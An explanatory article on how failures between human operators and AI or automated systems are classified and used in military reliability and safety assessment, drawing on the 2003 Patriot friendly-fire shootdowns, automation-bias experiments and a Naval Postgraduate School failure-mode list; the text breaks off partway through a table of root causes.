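# Taxonomies of human-AI teaming failures and their use in military reliability assessment

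## What a human-AI teaming failure is and what a reliability assessment asks

A human-AI teaming failure arises in the interaction between a person and an AI system that depend on each other to complete a task. For example, the person may accept a wrong recommendation or ignore a correct one. Armed forces are particularly interested in these failures because they are adding AI to work that people do quickly and under threat, such as sorting drone video or proposing targets. Such a mission can fail even when the software meets its specification and the operators have passed all their training courses.

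Engineers try to list a system's possible failures before they happen. A taxonomy catalogues these failures, giving each a definition and a place under a stated sorting principle. Before a system reaches its users, assessors use the taxonomy to judge how likely the system is to fail them. CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre for software and cybersecurity, describes the failures of traditional military systems as generally well understood. It lists human-machine teaming among the newer sources of mission failure, along with fragile AI models, faults in the data pipeline and adversarial attacks.

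### The basic terms

Reliability is the probability that a system completes a stated mission under stated conditions without failure. CSIAC describes it more loosely as an "ability" to complete the mission, but an assessor needs a probability to compare two systems. That probability applies only to the stated conditions. If a vehicle classifier is right 95% of the time over desert but hasn't been tested in a winter forest, its reliability there is still unknown.

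A failure mode is a specific way that a system, or an exchange within it, can fail to do what is needed. A root cause is the condition that produces it. For example, an analyst approving a wrong target label is a failure mode, and its root cause might be mislabelled training data or a training course that only showed analysts examples where the software was right. One root cause can produce several failure modes, so a list that mixes the two will include some problems twice.

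The word "hazard" comes from safety engineering. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event that results in death, injury, illness, property damage or environmental harm. A wider usage also includes loss of the mission. The standard's definition of a system includes personnel, so the operator is part of what is assessed.

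The usual reference for the term "human-AI team" is *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It adopts an older definition: one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Interdependence is the important part. The committee does not count a soldier's rifle, helmet or map as teammates, however heavily the soldier relies on them. It also holds that adding up the members' performances does not give the team's performance.

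The committee reports an objection to the word "team" from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that it misleads designers and users about what software can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" that leave the person plainly in control. The committee kept the metaphor but denied that it makes person and machine equal in authority. The choice of term makes little difference to the analysis of failures, since people can also fail to act on a supertool's warning. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-machine teaming" from "human-autonomy teaming" by how much independence the machine has, but military documents often use both terms, and "human-AI teaming", for much the same thing.

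### Telling a teaming failure from its neighbours

Several kinds of failure can occur when software labels vehicles in drone video and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. If the software labels a grain truck as a missile launcher, that is a model error. If the video link drops frames and the label lands on the wrong vehicle, that is an equipment failure. If the analyst decides to reject the label but hits the wrong key, that is an ordinary slip. It is a teaming failure if the analyst has the picture and enough time to look at it, but confirms the wrong "launcher" label because the last forty labels were right.

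Real cases often contain more than one of these. The confirmed grain truck involves both a model error and a teaming failure, and assessors should record both because the repairs differ. Better training data would address the model error, while a different display or drill may address the teaming failure. A teaming failure can also occur without a model error, as when the software correctly labels a real launcher but the analyst, tired of false labels, dismisses it.

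Teaming failures are hardest to distinguish from ordinary slips. Suppose the confirm and reject keys are side by side, and the software confirms automatically if the analyst does nothing for five seconds. Recording the resulting error as the analyst's slip would overlook the designers' responsibility for it.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and AI predates current AI. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms for how people deal with automation.

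- Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. An air-defence crew changes from automatic to manual engagement when friendly aircraft enter its sector.
- Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. An intelligence analyst forwards every target the software flags without opening the imagery.
- Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. A tank crew mutes its missile-warning receiver after a night of false alarms.
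- Abuse is automation by designers and managers without due regard for what it does to human performance. A headquarters buys sorting software, cuts a watch team from four people to one, and leaves that one to supervise whatever the software cannot handle.

Abuse is the only one of these that the operator doesn't commit. Parasuraman and Riley observed that it can also promote misuse and disuse, so an investigator who looks only at the operator's behaviour may miss the root cause.

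They attribute disuse partly to designers, who often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. Suppose a warning receiver catches 99% of missile launches and sounds falsely in 1% of the minutes without one. If one minute in a thousand contains a launch, the receiver will give about ten false alarms for every true one. A crew that mutes it is right that most of its alarms are false, but will miss the warning of a real launch.

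Military researchers took up the terms early. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), an Army Research Laboratory report, applied the terms misuse and disuse to automated aids and noted that research had found operators doing both.

Two more terms have since been added, automation bias and trust calibration. Automation bias is a systematic tendency to overrely on a machine by giving its output more weight than the other evidence justifies. For example, a watch officer sees the label "hostile" and discounts a civilian transponder reply on the same screen. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how far the system merits that reliance in the situation at hand. The aim is to improve this match, not to raise or lower trust in general. A drone crew has calibrated its trust well if it lets software track vehicles over open desert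 but tracks them by hand in towns where trials went badly.

### Why the team needs its own assessment

An operator and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two would alone, even if the AI has been tested and the operator trained. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. The operator accepts 70% of its wrong outputs and rejects 5% of its right ones. Assume that the operator puts right every wrong output that he or she rejects, and that every right output rejected becomes an error. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong; the operator lets 70 through and repairs 30. Of the 900 right outputs, the operator spoils 45. The team therefore makes 115 errors where the AI alone would have made 100:

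0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115, or 11.5%.

In general, the team's error rate is p × a + (1 − p) × r, where p is the AI's error rate, a is the share of wrong outputs the operator accepts, and r is the share of right outputs the operator rejects. The team beats the AI when the operator corrects more errors than he or she introduces, that is, when p × (1 − a) is greater than (1 − p) × r. With the other figures held fixed, the team would instead beat the AI if the operator accepted fewer than 55% of the wrong outputs, or rejected fewer than about 3.3% of the right ones.

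| Case | AI alone errs | Team errs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 11.5% |
| Operator accepts only 50% of wrong outputs | 10% | 9.5% |
| Operator rejects only 2% of right outputs | 10% | 8.8% |
| AI improves to 95% right, same operator behaviour | 5% | 8.25% |
| AI is only 80% right, same operator behaviour | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows complicate the case for buying an upgrade. This operator improves on the AI's results when the AI errs more than about one time in seven, but makes them worse when it errs less often. Improving the AI still lowers the team's error rate, but by less than one would expect from the component test, unless the operator's behaviour also changes.

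Reliability concerns whole missions, over which small differences compound. If a mission needs ten such independent decisions and a single error ruins it, the AI alone completes about 35% of missions and the team about 29%.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the operator double-checks and reaches the right answer in half of the wrongly rejected cases, the team's error rate falls to 9.25% and the team does better than the AI alone. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. In the starting case, the team does better if a wrongly rejected output is less than two-thirds as harmful as a wrongly accepted one, which is easy to imagine where acceptance means firing a missile. The operator's error rates will also vary with fatigue and time pressure, and cases that are hard for the software may be hard for the person too. The figures here are invented. Experiments on overreliance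 can supply measured ones, but testing the AI by itself cannot provide the two operator rates.

### The state of knowledge in 2022, and since

The National Academies committee reached a compatible view without using algebra. It judged that a human-AI team will outperform either member alone, as is commonly assumed, only if people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in good time. It also warned that a team may do objectively worse than people working without AI support. The calculation above leaves out this comparison, but an assessor needs it because a unit considering a new system usually has people already doing the job.

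The committee's findings on testing were mostly about gaps. Human behaviour and the environment had always made military trials uncertain, but AI added blind spots, which are conditions in which the software fails unexpectedly. The Pentagon's staged testing did not explicitly account for them. The committee thought staged testing was reasonable for deterministic systems, which behave the same way every time, but unsustainable for AI that developers update constantly. It wanted user tests before each software update and a repository where users could log erroneous or unexpected behaviour.

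In one of its examples, software for detecting diabetic eye disease matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only in the field. In another, from a study the committee cites, an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time the humans on the team also became less forthcoming, a change that a single-session test would probably miss.

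Researchers had well-validated measures of workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). For trust and for people's understanding of an AI system, they had a growing number of competing scales but had not settled how reliable or valid those scales were.

Later work has organised the field more than it has closed these gaps. In 2025, Chen and colleagues compiled metrics and testbeds from across the literature but still listed standardised benchmarks and testbeds as a need. They also cited an earlier review of 76 human-autonomy studies, most of which were done in laboratories and were of limited use for real operations. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautioned that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance. Assessors have more guidance than in 2022, but apparently no agreed instrument for assessing the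 human-AI exchange itself.

### From a list of failures to a level of risk

The most common engineering method for turning a list of failures into priorities is failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. Analysts go through a system function by function. For each function they write down how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause it and what would catch it. They then score severity, occurrence and detection, typically from 1 to 10, and multiply:

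priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

A higher detection score means the failure is harder to detect, with 10 for one that nobody would notice in time. Teams work first on the failures whose scores have the highest product. A known weakness of this method is that the scores are rankings, so multiplying them gives a number that looks more exact than it is. A failure scored 10 × 2 × 5 and one scored 4 × 5 × 5 both come to 100, though the first may kill someone and the second may only be a nuisance.

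Teaming failures make the detection score especially hard to set. In an FMEA of hardware or software, analysts often count the human operator as the safeguard. Suppose a wrong target label has severity 9 and occurrence 4, and the analysts set detection at 3 because a person reviews each label. The product is 108. If that person approves most wrong labels, the detection score might need to be 8, which would raise the product to 288 with no change in the software.

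MIL-STD-882E works differently. It concerns safety, which it defines as freedom from conditions that can cause the harms in its definition of a hazard, and it combines two ratings instead of three. Its 2012 text has four severity categories:

- Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million.
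- Marginal covers an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss from $100,000 up to $1 million.
- Negligible covers anything less.

Each category also has an environmental criterion. The six probability levels are Frequent (A), Probable (B), Occasional (C), Remote (D), Improbable (E) and Eliminated (F). A risk matrix converts each pair of severity and probability into a risk level. For each severity, the table below lists the probability levels that give each risk level.

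| Severity | High risk | Serious risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A to C | D | E | none |
| Critical | A and B | C | D and E | none |
| Marginal | none | A and B | C to E | none |
| Negligible | none | none | A and B | C to E |

Level F, Eliminated, is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Suppose a crew might approve an engagement of a friendly aircraft because of a wrong label. The severity is Catastrophic. If analysts judge the event unlikely but possible in the life of the system, its probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. Better training might justify lowering the probability to Improbable, and the risk to Medium, but the standard forbids using training, doctrine or warnings to move any hazard to Eliminated. The standard also ranks remedies, with design changes at the top and procedures and training at the bottom, and advises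 against relying on the bottom rank alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Telling the operator to check is probably the cheapest remedy, but it is about the weakest under this scheme.

The standard recommends measured frequencies over verbal estimates, and defines Improbable as a probability below roughly one in a million. No trial with human crews comes close to demonstrating a rate that low. Even 300 engagements without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in a hundred. Assessors will therefore usually have to judge the probability level of teaming failures in words.

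The edition in force appears to be the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), dated 27 September 2023, which a commercial standards catalogue lists as active and most current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon engineering officials, explained in their briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that Change 1 added material on civilian harm. They also reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. No 882F seems to have come out since, and the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E.

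Safety and reliability are separate properties, and a human-AI team can fail at one without failing at the other. An air-defence battery that stops every incoming missile and also shoots down an allied jet may have completed its mission, but it has killed a pilot. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. A battery whose software refers every decision to an overloaded crew might let missiles through without directly harming anybody. A safety matrix is poorly suited to identifying this second kind of failure, because the enemy causes the harm, but such failures are the first concern of a reliability assessment. The Army's scorecard, which rates a developer's engineering work for reliability risk, is a tool for assessing reliability rather than safety.

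### Who assesses a US system before fielding

In the United States, several bodies do the work in turn. Developmental testing comes first, while the design can still change, and the programme office and its contractors do most of it. The Pentagon office that oversees this stage published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. On its introductory web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the same office acknowledges that the methods and tools for assessing such systems are still emerging.

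Operational testing follows, in which military users try the system in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. This stage is the most likely to expose a teaming failure, because the people who will operate the system use it under some pressure. The services' own test agencies run the trials, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office within the Pentagon, oversees the more important programmes. In December 2024 that office issued a general policy, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), and a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024).

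Someone must then decide whether to release the system and accept the remaining risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the users' representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (2026) describes a new Army policy that gives the release decision to portfolio acquisition executives, who run groups of related programmes. They weigh risk together with schedule, sustainment and operational factors. The Army tried the approach on 26 programmes and reported faster decisions, less paperwork and better collaboration with its safety and testing staff.

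The independent office has shrunk in the meantime. Military Times reported the findings of a Government Accountability Office audit in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A May 2025 order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and staffing had recovered only to 45 by that September. The list of programmes under its oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, in some cases because tests were complete or programmes had been cancelled. But staff told the auditors that they now covered more weapons, often outside their own background. The auditors concluded that systems are more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though they did not identify a fielded system where this had happened. Outsiders may now find such systems harder to spot, because the Pentagon was ending the public versions of its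 test reports, as Terrill reported that August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

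## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system in which soldiers in a control van supervise a radar and a group of missile launchers. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the two crew of a British Tornado on 22 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Both times, the system falsely reported an incoming enemy missile and the soldiers believed the report.

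Much of the American record remains secret. The fullest public accounts come from the British Ministry of Defence, from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, and from John Hawley, an Army psychologist. Hawley reviewed the shootdowns in 2004 at the request of the commanding general of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school.

### How Patriot classified and fired

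Patriot used rule-based automation, not machine learning. Engineers wrote criteria for each kind of threat, and the software compared each radar track's flight profile and other characteristics with those criteria, including whether the object answered an identification signal. It then showed the crew a symbol for the type that the track matched.

Patriot had a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator had to authorise firing, and an automatic mode, in which the system fired unless an operator stopped it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where tracks were more cluttered and ambiguous. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its rules were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft, and the first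 guidance to units was not to use that mode. The Army's attitude changed after 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning at night to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile struck, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

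The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their display marked an object heading straight for them as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed against an anti-radiation missile.

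The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but it lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little information about other traffic in the area to check the symbol against.

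The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on the particular threats in Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

It isn't clear how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence gives a figure of about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither account says so. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a crew with a minute might have time to radio a neighbouring battery, while a crew with less than 10 seconds needs a better display or a rule that forbids the shot.

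### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. Hawley reports that units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it could choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard relied on everyone remembering that, in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready would make the system fire at any target it had already chosen.

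On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq, near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary by US Central Command. A battery reported an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. All three groups of operators were wrong, but their agreement made them more confident.

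The accounts differ on what the soldiers did next. In the Post's report, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's, the officer directing the battle gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a summary by Central Command that is closer to Hawley's account. According to the summary, the centre violated proper procedures by ordering the battery to launch status. The NBC News Clone page is a weak source because it is an unofficial copy of a news story.

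Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley, however, writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the jet while searching for its target with its own seeker.

These two versions would belong in different categories of a catalogue. If the officer ordered a launch because he believed the label, the failure was overreliance. If he ordered readiness and the system fired, the failure was mode confusion, which means losing track of what the automation will do in its current setting. More scepticism about the label might have prevented either failure, but a clearer warning that the system was in automatic mode would help only with mode confusion.

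### What the inquiries found

The official bodies agreed on many of the facts but stressed different causes. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The other seven were Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The published summary does not rank them.

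The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war and identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. And Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited a war with nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties, although the board accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design.

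Hawley's explanation of why such an incident had become likely starts with designers who automated functions without working out what the operators would still have to do, which Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that knowledge did not reach the training courses. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Developers assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. This was equivalent to giving the crew a good detection score in an FMEA without any evidence.

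### Sorting the findings

The table below sorts the main findings by whether the failure arose in equipment (including software), procedure, training, or the exchange between crew and machine. The last column lists other categories an analyst could reasonably choose.

| Finding | Main category | Could also be |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado's transponder failed without a cockpit warning | Equipment | Procedure, since nobody confirmed a reply after take-off |
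| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq | Equipment | Procedure, since nobody narrowed them before the war |
| Battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Procedure | Equipment, since poor communications may have delayed the codes |
| Battery operated before its communications equipment arrived | Procedure | Equipment; teaming, since the crew could not check the label |
| Crews learned to trust the system and not to spot false alarms | Training | Teaming |
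| Patriot crew accepted the wrong symbol for the Tornado | Teaming | Training; procedure, since the rules allowed the shot |
| Interference produced a false missile track | Equipment | None |
| Two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's error | Teaming | Procedure |
| Order to make launchers ready led to an automatic launch | Teaming | Equipment, training or procedure |

Only one of the nine findings fits a single category. The hardest to classify is the launch that followed the order to make launchers ready. An engineer could blame a design that let one command do two things, a trainer could say the officer should have known the mode, and a commander could point to the hurried change of procedure after the Tornado shootdown. All three would be right, but each explanation calls for a different fix. An analyst who has to choose one will probably choose the one their own organisation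 can act on.

The British board's eight factors don't include the crew's acceptance of the wrong symbol. The soldiers had followed their rules, so by the board's standards their conduct didn't need a separate entry. A catalogue copied from official findings could therefore omit the teaming failure in one of the best-known cases. To find it, an analyst has to reconstruct what the crew saw and what they could have checked.

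### Where hindsight does the sorting

An Army board treated the F/A-18 shootdown as an individual's error. It recommended a reprimand for the officer who directed the engagement, finding that he had enough evidence to stop it after launch but did not. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. According to The Washington Post, Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

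One way to check for hindsight bias is to ask how investigators would have classified the same decision if the label had been right. If a real anti-radiation missile had been flying at the battery in Kuwait, a crew that waited for the track to change might have died, and an inquiry might have classified their hesitation as disuse. Patriot units had the same culture of quick, trusting engagement when they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A catalogue drawn only from the shootdowns leaves out this benefit of trusting the system.

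Hawley's account needs the same check, because he wrote it after the shootdowns and had long opposed relying on the automatic mode. He had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, which is better evidence than a warning remembered afterwards. But the paper doesn't show how many equally serious warnings about other weapons were not followed by failures.

The inquiries also left open how much it would help to give people more control. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight of the system's major actions. Hawley supported better supervision but doubted that people can do it reliably, since they are poor at staying alert through long, uneventful periods. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from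 combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. The restriction did no harm in 2003 because no more missiles came.

Later tests suggest that the training problem persisted. In a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, Hawley observed that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that Patriot hit all five targets in the trial of a later version, but that training still didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. DOT&E had found the same training problem in three earlier trials.

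### What carries over to machine learning

A soldier with a symbol on a screen, a minute to decide and a broken radio link faces much the same problem whether engineers wrote the classification rules or a model learned them from data. Several features of the 2003 cases therefore also apply to systems that use machine learning: the crew's lack of independent information, training that rewarded quick agreement, confusion about modes, and a safeguard that created a new way to fail. The mismatch between Patriot's generic criteria and the actual threat in Iraq also resembles what happens when a learned model is used in conditions its training data did not cover.

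A neural network would be harder to diagnose and repair than the Patriot's software. The British board could establish which criteria the Tornado had met and say that they should have been tighter, but a neural network has no such list of criteria to inspect. Its developers can retrain it, but they then have to test it again to find out what else has changed. After each update, the network may also make different mistakes from the ones its operators have learned to expect.

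In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that the failure of 2003 lay in a single battery's identification system, whereas a faulty AI model would repeat its error at every site that ran it. The claim about AI is plausible, but the contrast seems overdrawn, because conventional software also repeats its errors across sites. The board traced the Tornado's misclassification to generic criteria in Patriot's software rather than a defect in one battery, and two batteries reported the same false missile before Patriot shot down the F/A-18.

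### What experiments add

Inquiries begin after a disaster, but experimenters can set how often a machine errs and count how often people notice. In their 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. The instruments always showed the events correctly. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those working without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. Students with the aid apparently relied on it in place of some of the checking it was meant to support.

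*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to a military one. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images and judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers about 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment and 67% in an online one. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%. However, the participants were not soldiers and the images were hard to judge, so some participants may have reasonably assumed the robot had detected something they had missed.

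In their 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them reconsider after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If military operators behave the same way, a short introductory course could make overreliance worse. The study can't establish this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone.

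A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues bears on training more directly, although its task was medical. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. Training evidently did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. Neither group worked without the model, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better alone.

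Other results don't fit a simple account of overreliance. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, most of them not military. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (a standardised difference of −0.23), but considerably better than people without AI (0.64). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. This is consistent with the previous section's calculation, in which the value of an operator's corrections depends on how often the machine errs.

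These studies show that overreliance can be large and varies with the person and the task. None of them shows how often a trained missile crew, afraid for their lives, would accept a false label.

### A mechanism but not a frequency

The Patriot shootdowns confirm two mechanisms that a catalogue of failures can include. A trained crew following its rules can fire on an aircraft because of a wrong label, and operators who make the same mistake can strengthen one another's confidence in it. Hawley's account adds a third, an automatic launch after an order to make ready, but this is less certain because the sources conflict. One well-documented case is enough that an assessor of another air-defence system can't dismiss these failures as imaginary.

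The cases are much weaker evidence of how often such failures occur, because the rate depends on what one counts. Two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft, so 18% of launches were mistakes, the figure that alarmed the Army. The danger to a friendly flight was about one in 20,000, based on the same two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition sorties. The rate per launch is also uncertain, since two in eleven is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. That range assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but the Army had changed its launch procedure between the two shootdowns.

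Neither figure gives the share of wrong outputs that operators accept, which is needed to calculate team error. Finding that share would require knowing how many false missile labels the crews saw and rejected. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes television reporter Robert Riggs, who found that spurious missile tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, and that soldiers had used unreliable mobile phones to check them with other batteries. If 300 of these had been comparable to the two fatal cases, the crews would have accepted fewer than 1% of them. Many were probably not comparable, since a track may vanish or never call for a decision. Still, the report casts doubt on the idea that Patriot crews believed whatever the screen showed them.

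Adding more accidents wouldn't solve this problem. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* uses the Navy's investigation to reconstruct how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman in December 2024. The outcome resembles that of April 2003, but a catalogue should list the two together only if the crews made the same kind of mistake. A longer list of shootdowns would also leave out the times a crew doubted the label and held fire. Those rarely lead to an inquiry, so an assessor who wants a rate has to collect them in exercises and trials, or from logs that record every false label and how the crew responded.

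## The Naval Postgraduate School's list of failure modes and root causes

In 2021 researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, listed ways in which an AI system for weapons decisions could fail. Such a list can include failures that have not yet happened, which accident inquiries cannot supply. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) proposed using the list in the safety review that Navy weapons must pass before they are fielded. Bruce Nagy was a research engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, and Scot Miller was a former Navy pilot on the school's research faculty.

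### Twelve failure modes

The list sorts twelve failure modes by whether the trouble starts in the software, in its use or with an enemy.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System produces a faulty or poor recommendation | Biased outcomes; skewed outcomes; uncertain outcomes |
| Human-machine operation issues | Operators lack trust in the system; trust it too much; ignore it; misunderstand its recommendations; introduce errors into it |
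| System under attack | Adversary takes control of the system; corrupts it and its outputs; jams it or shuts it down; gains access to its information |

Nagy and Miller don't define the entries, and two analysts could easily disagree about whether an outcome was "biased" or "skewed". The categories also overlap, since an enemy who corrupts the data will cause faulty recommendations.

An example helps distinguish the five human-machine modes. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) describes a student project about a ship that defends itself against drone swarms with a laser. The crew can shoot first at the closest drone or at the armed one, and machine-learning models predicted whether each tactic would win. One model was right about 33 of 34 simulated fights with the armed-drone tactic, but only 27 of 35 with the closest-drone tactic. Suppose a real ship used a model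 like this as a decision aid.

- Operators lack trust. The crew works out each recommendation again by hand, and the drones arrive before it has finished.
- Operators trust the system too much. Having seen the aid do well with one tactic, the crew accepts its predictions about the other without question.
- Operators ignore the system. The watch officer is busy on the radio and never looks at the recommendation.
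- Operators misunderstand the recommendation. The screen shows 90%, meaning the chance of winning the whole fight, and the officer takes it for the chance of hitting the next drone.
- Operators introduce errors. A sailor enters six drones instead of sixteen, and the aid gives good advice for the wrong fight.

Lack of trust is an attitude that may cause a behaviour, ignoring the system, but either can occur without the other. The officer on the radio may ignore the aid despite trusting it completely, and a sailor who distrusts it may still follow it under orders.

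Most of the list is close to Parasuraman and Riley's misuse and disuse. None of the twelve modes matches their fourth term, abuse, although poor decisions by designers and managers contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. The officer who may have forgotten that Patriot was in automatic mode does not fit the list well either, because its entry on misunderstanding covers only the system's recommendations and predictions. The list also has no entry for two crews that reinforce each other's mistake.

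### Thirty-one root causes

A second table gives 31 root causes in eight groups.

| Group | Root causes |
|---|---|
| Training data (7) | Biased; incomplete; corrupted; mislabelled; mis-associated; lacking rare examples; unrepresentative |
| Data validation (4) | Poor collection methods; poor validation methods; improper criteria; insufficient validation |
| Learning algorithm (4) | Underfitting; overfitting; wrong cost function; wrong type of algorithm |
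| Operational data (3) | Uncertain or erroneous; corrupted; of a type the system was not designed to handle |
| Operational complexity (2) | Events move too fast for the human-machine decision process; too many options, or no workable one |
| Operator trust (4) | Lack of explainability; lack of confidence; overreliance; insufficient training or experience |
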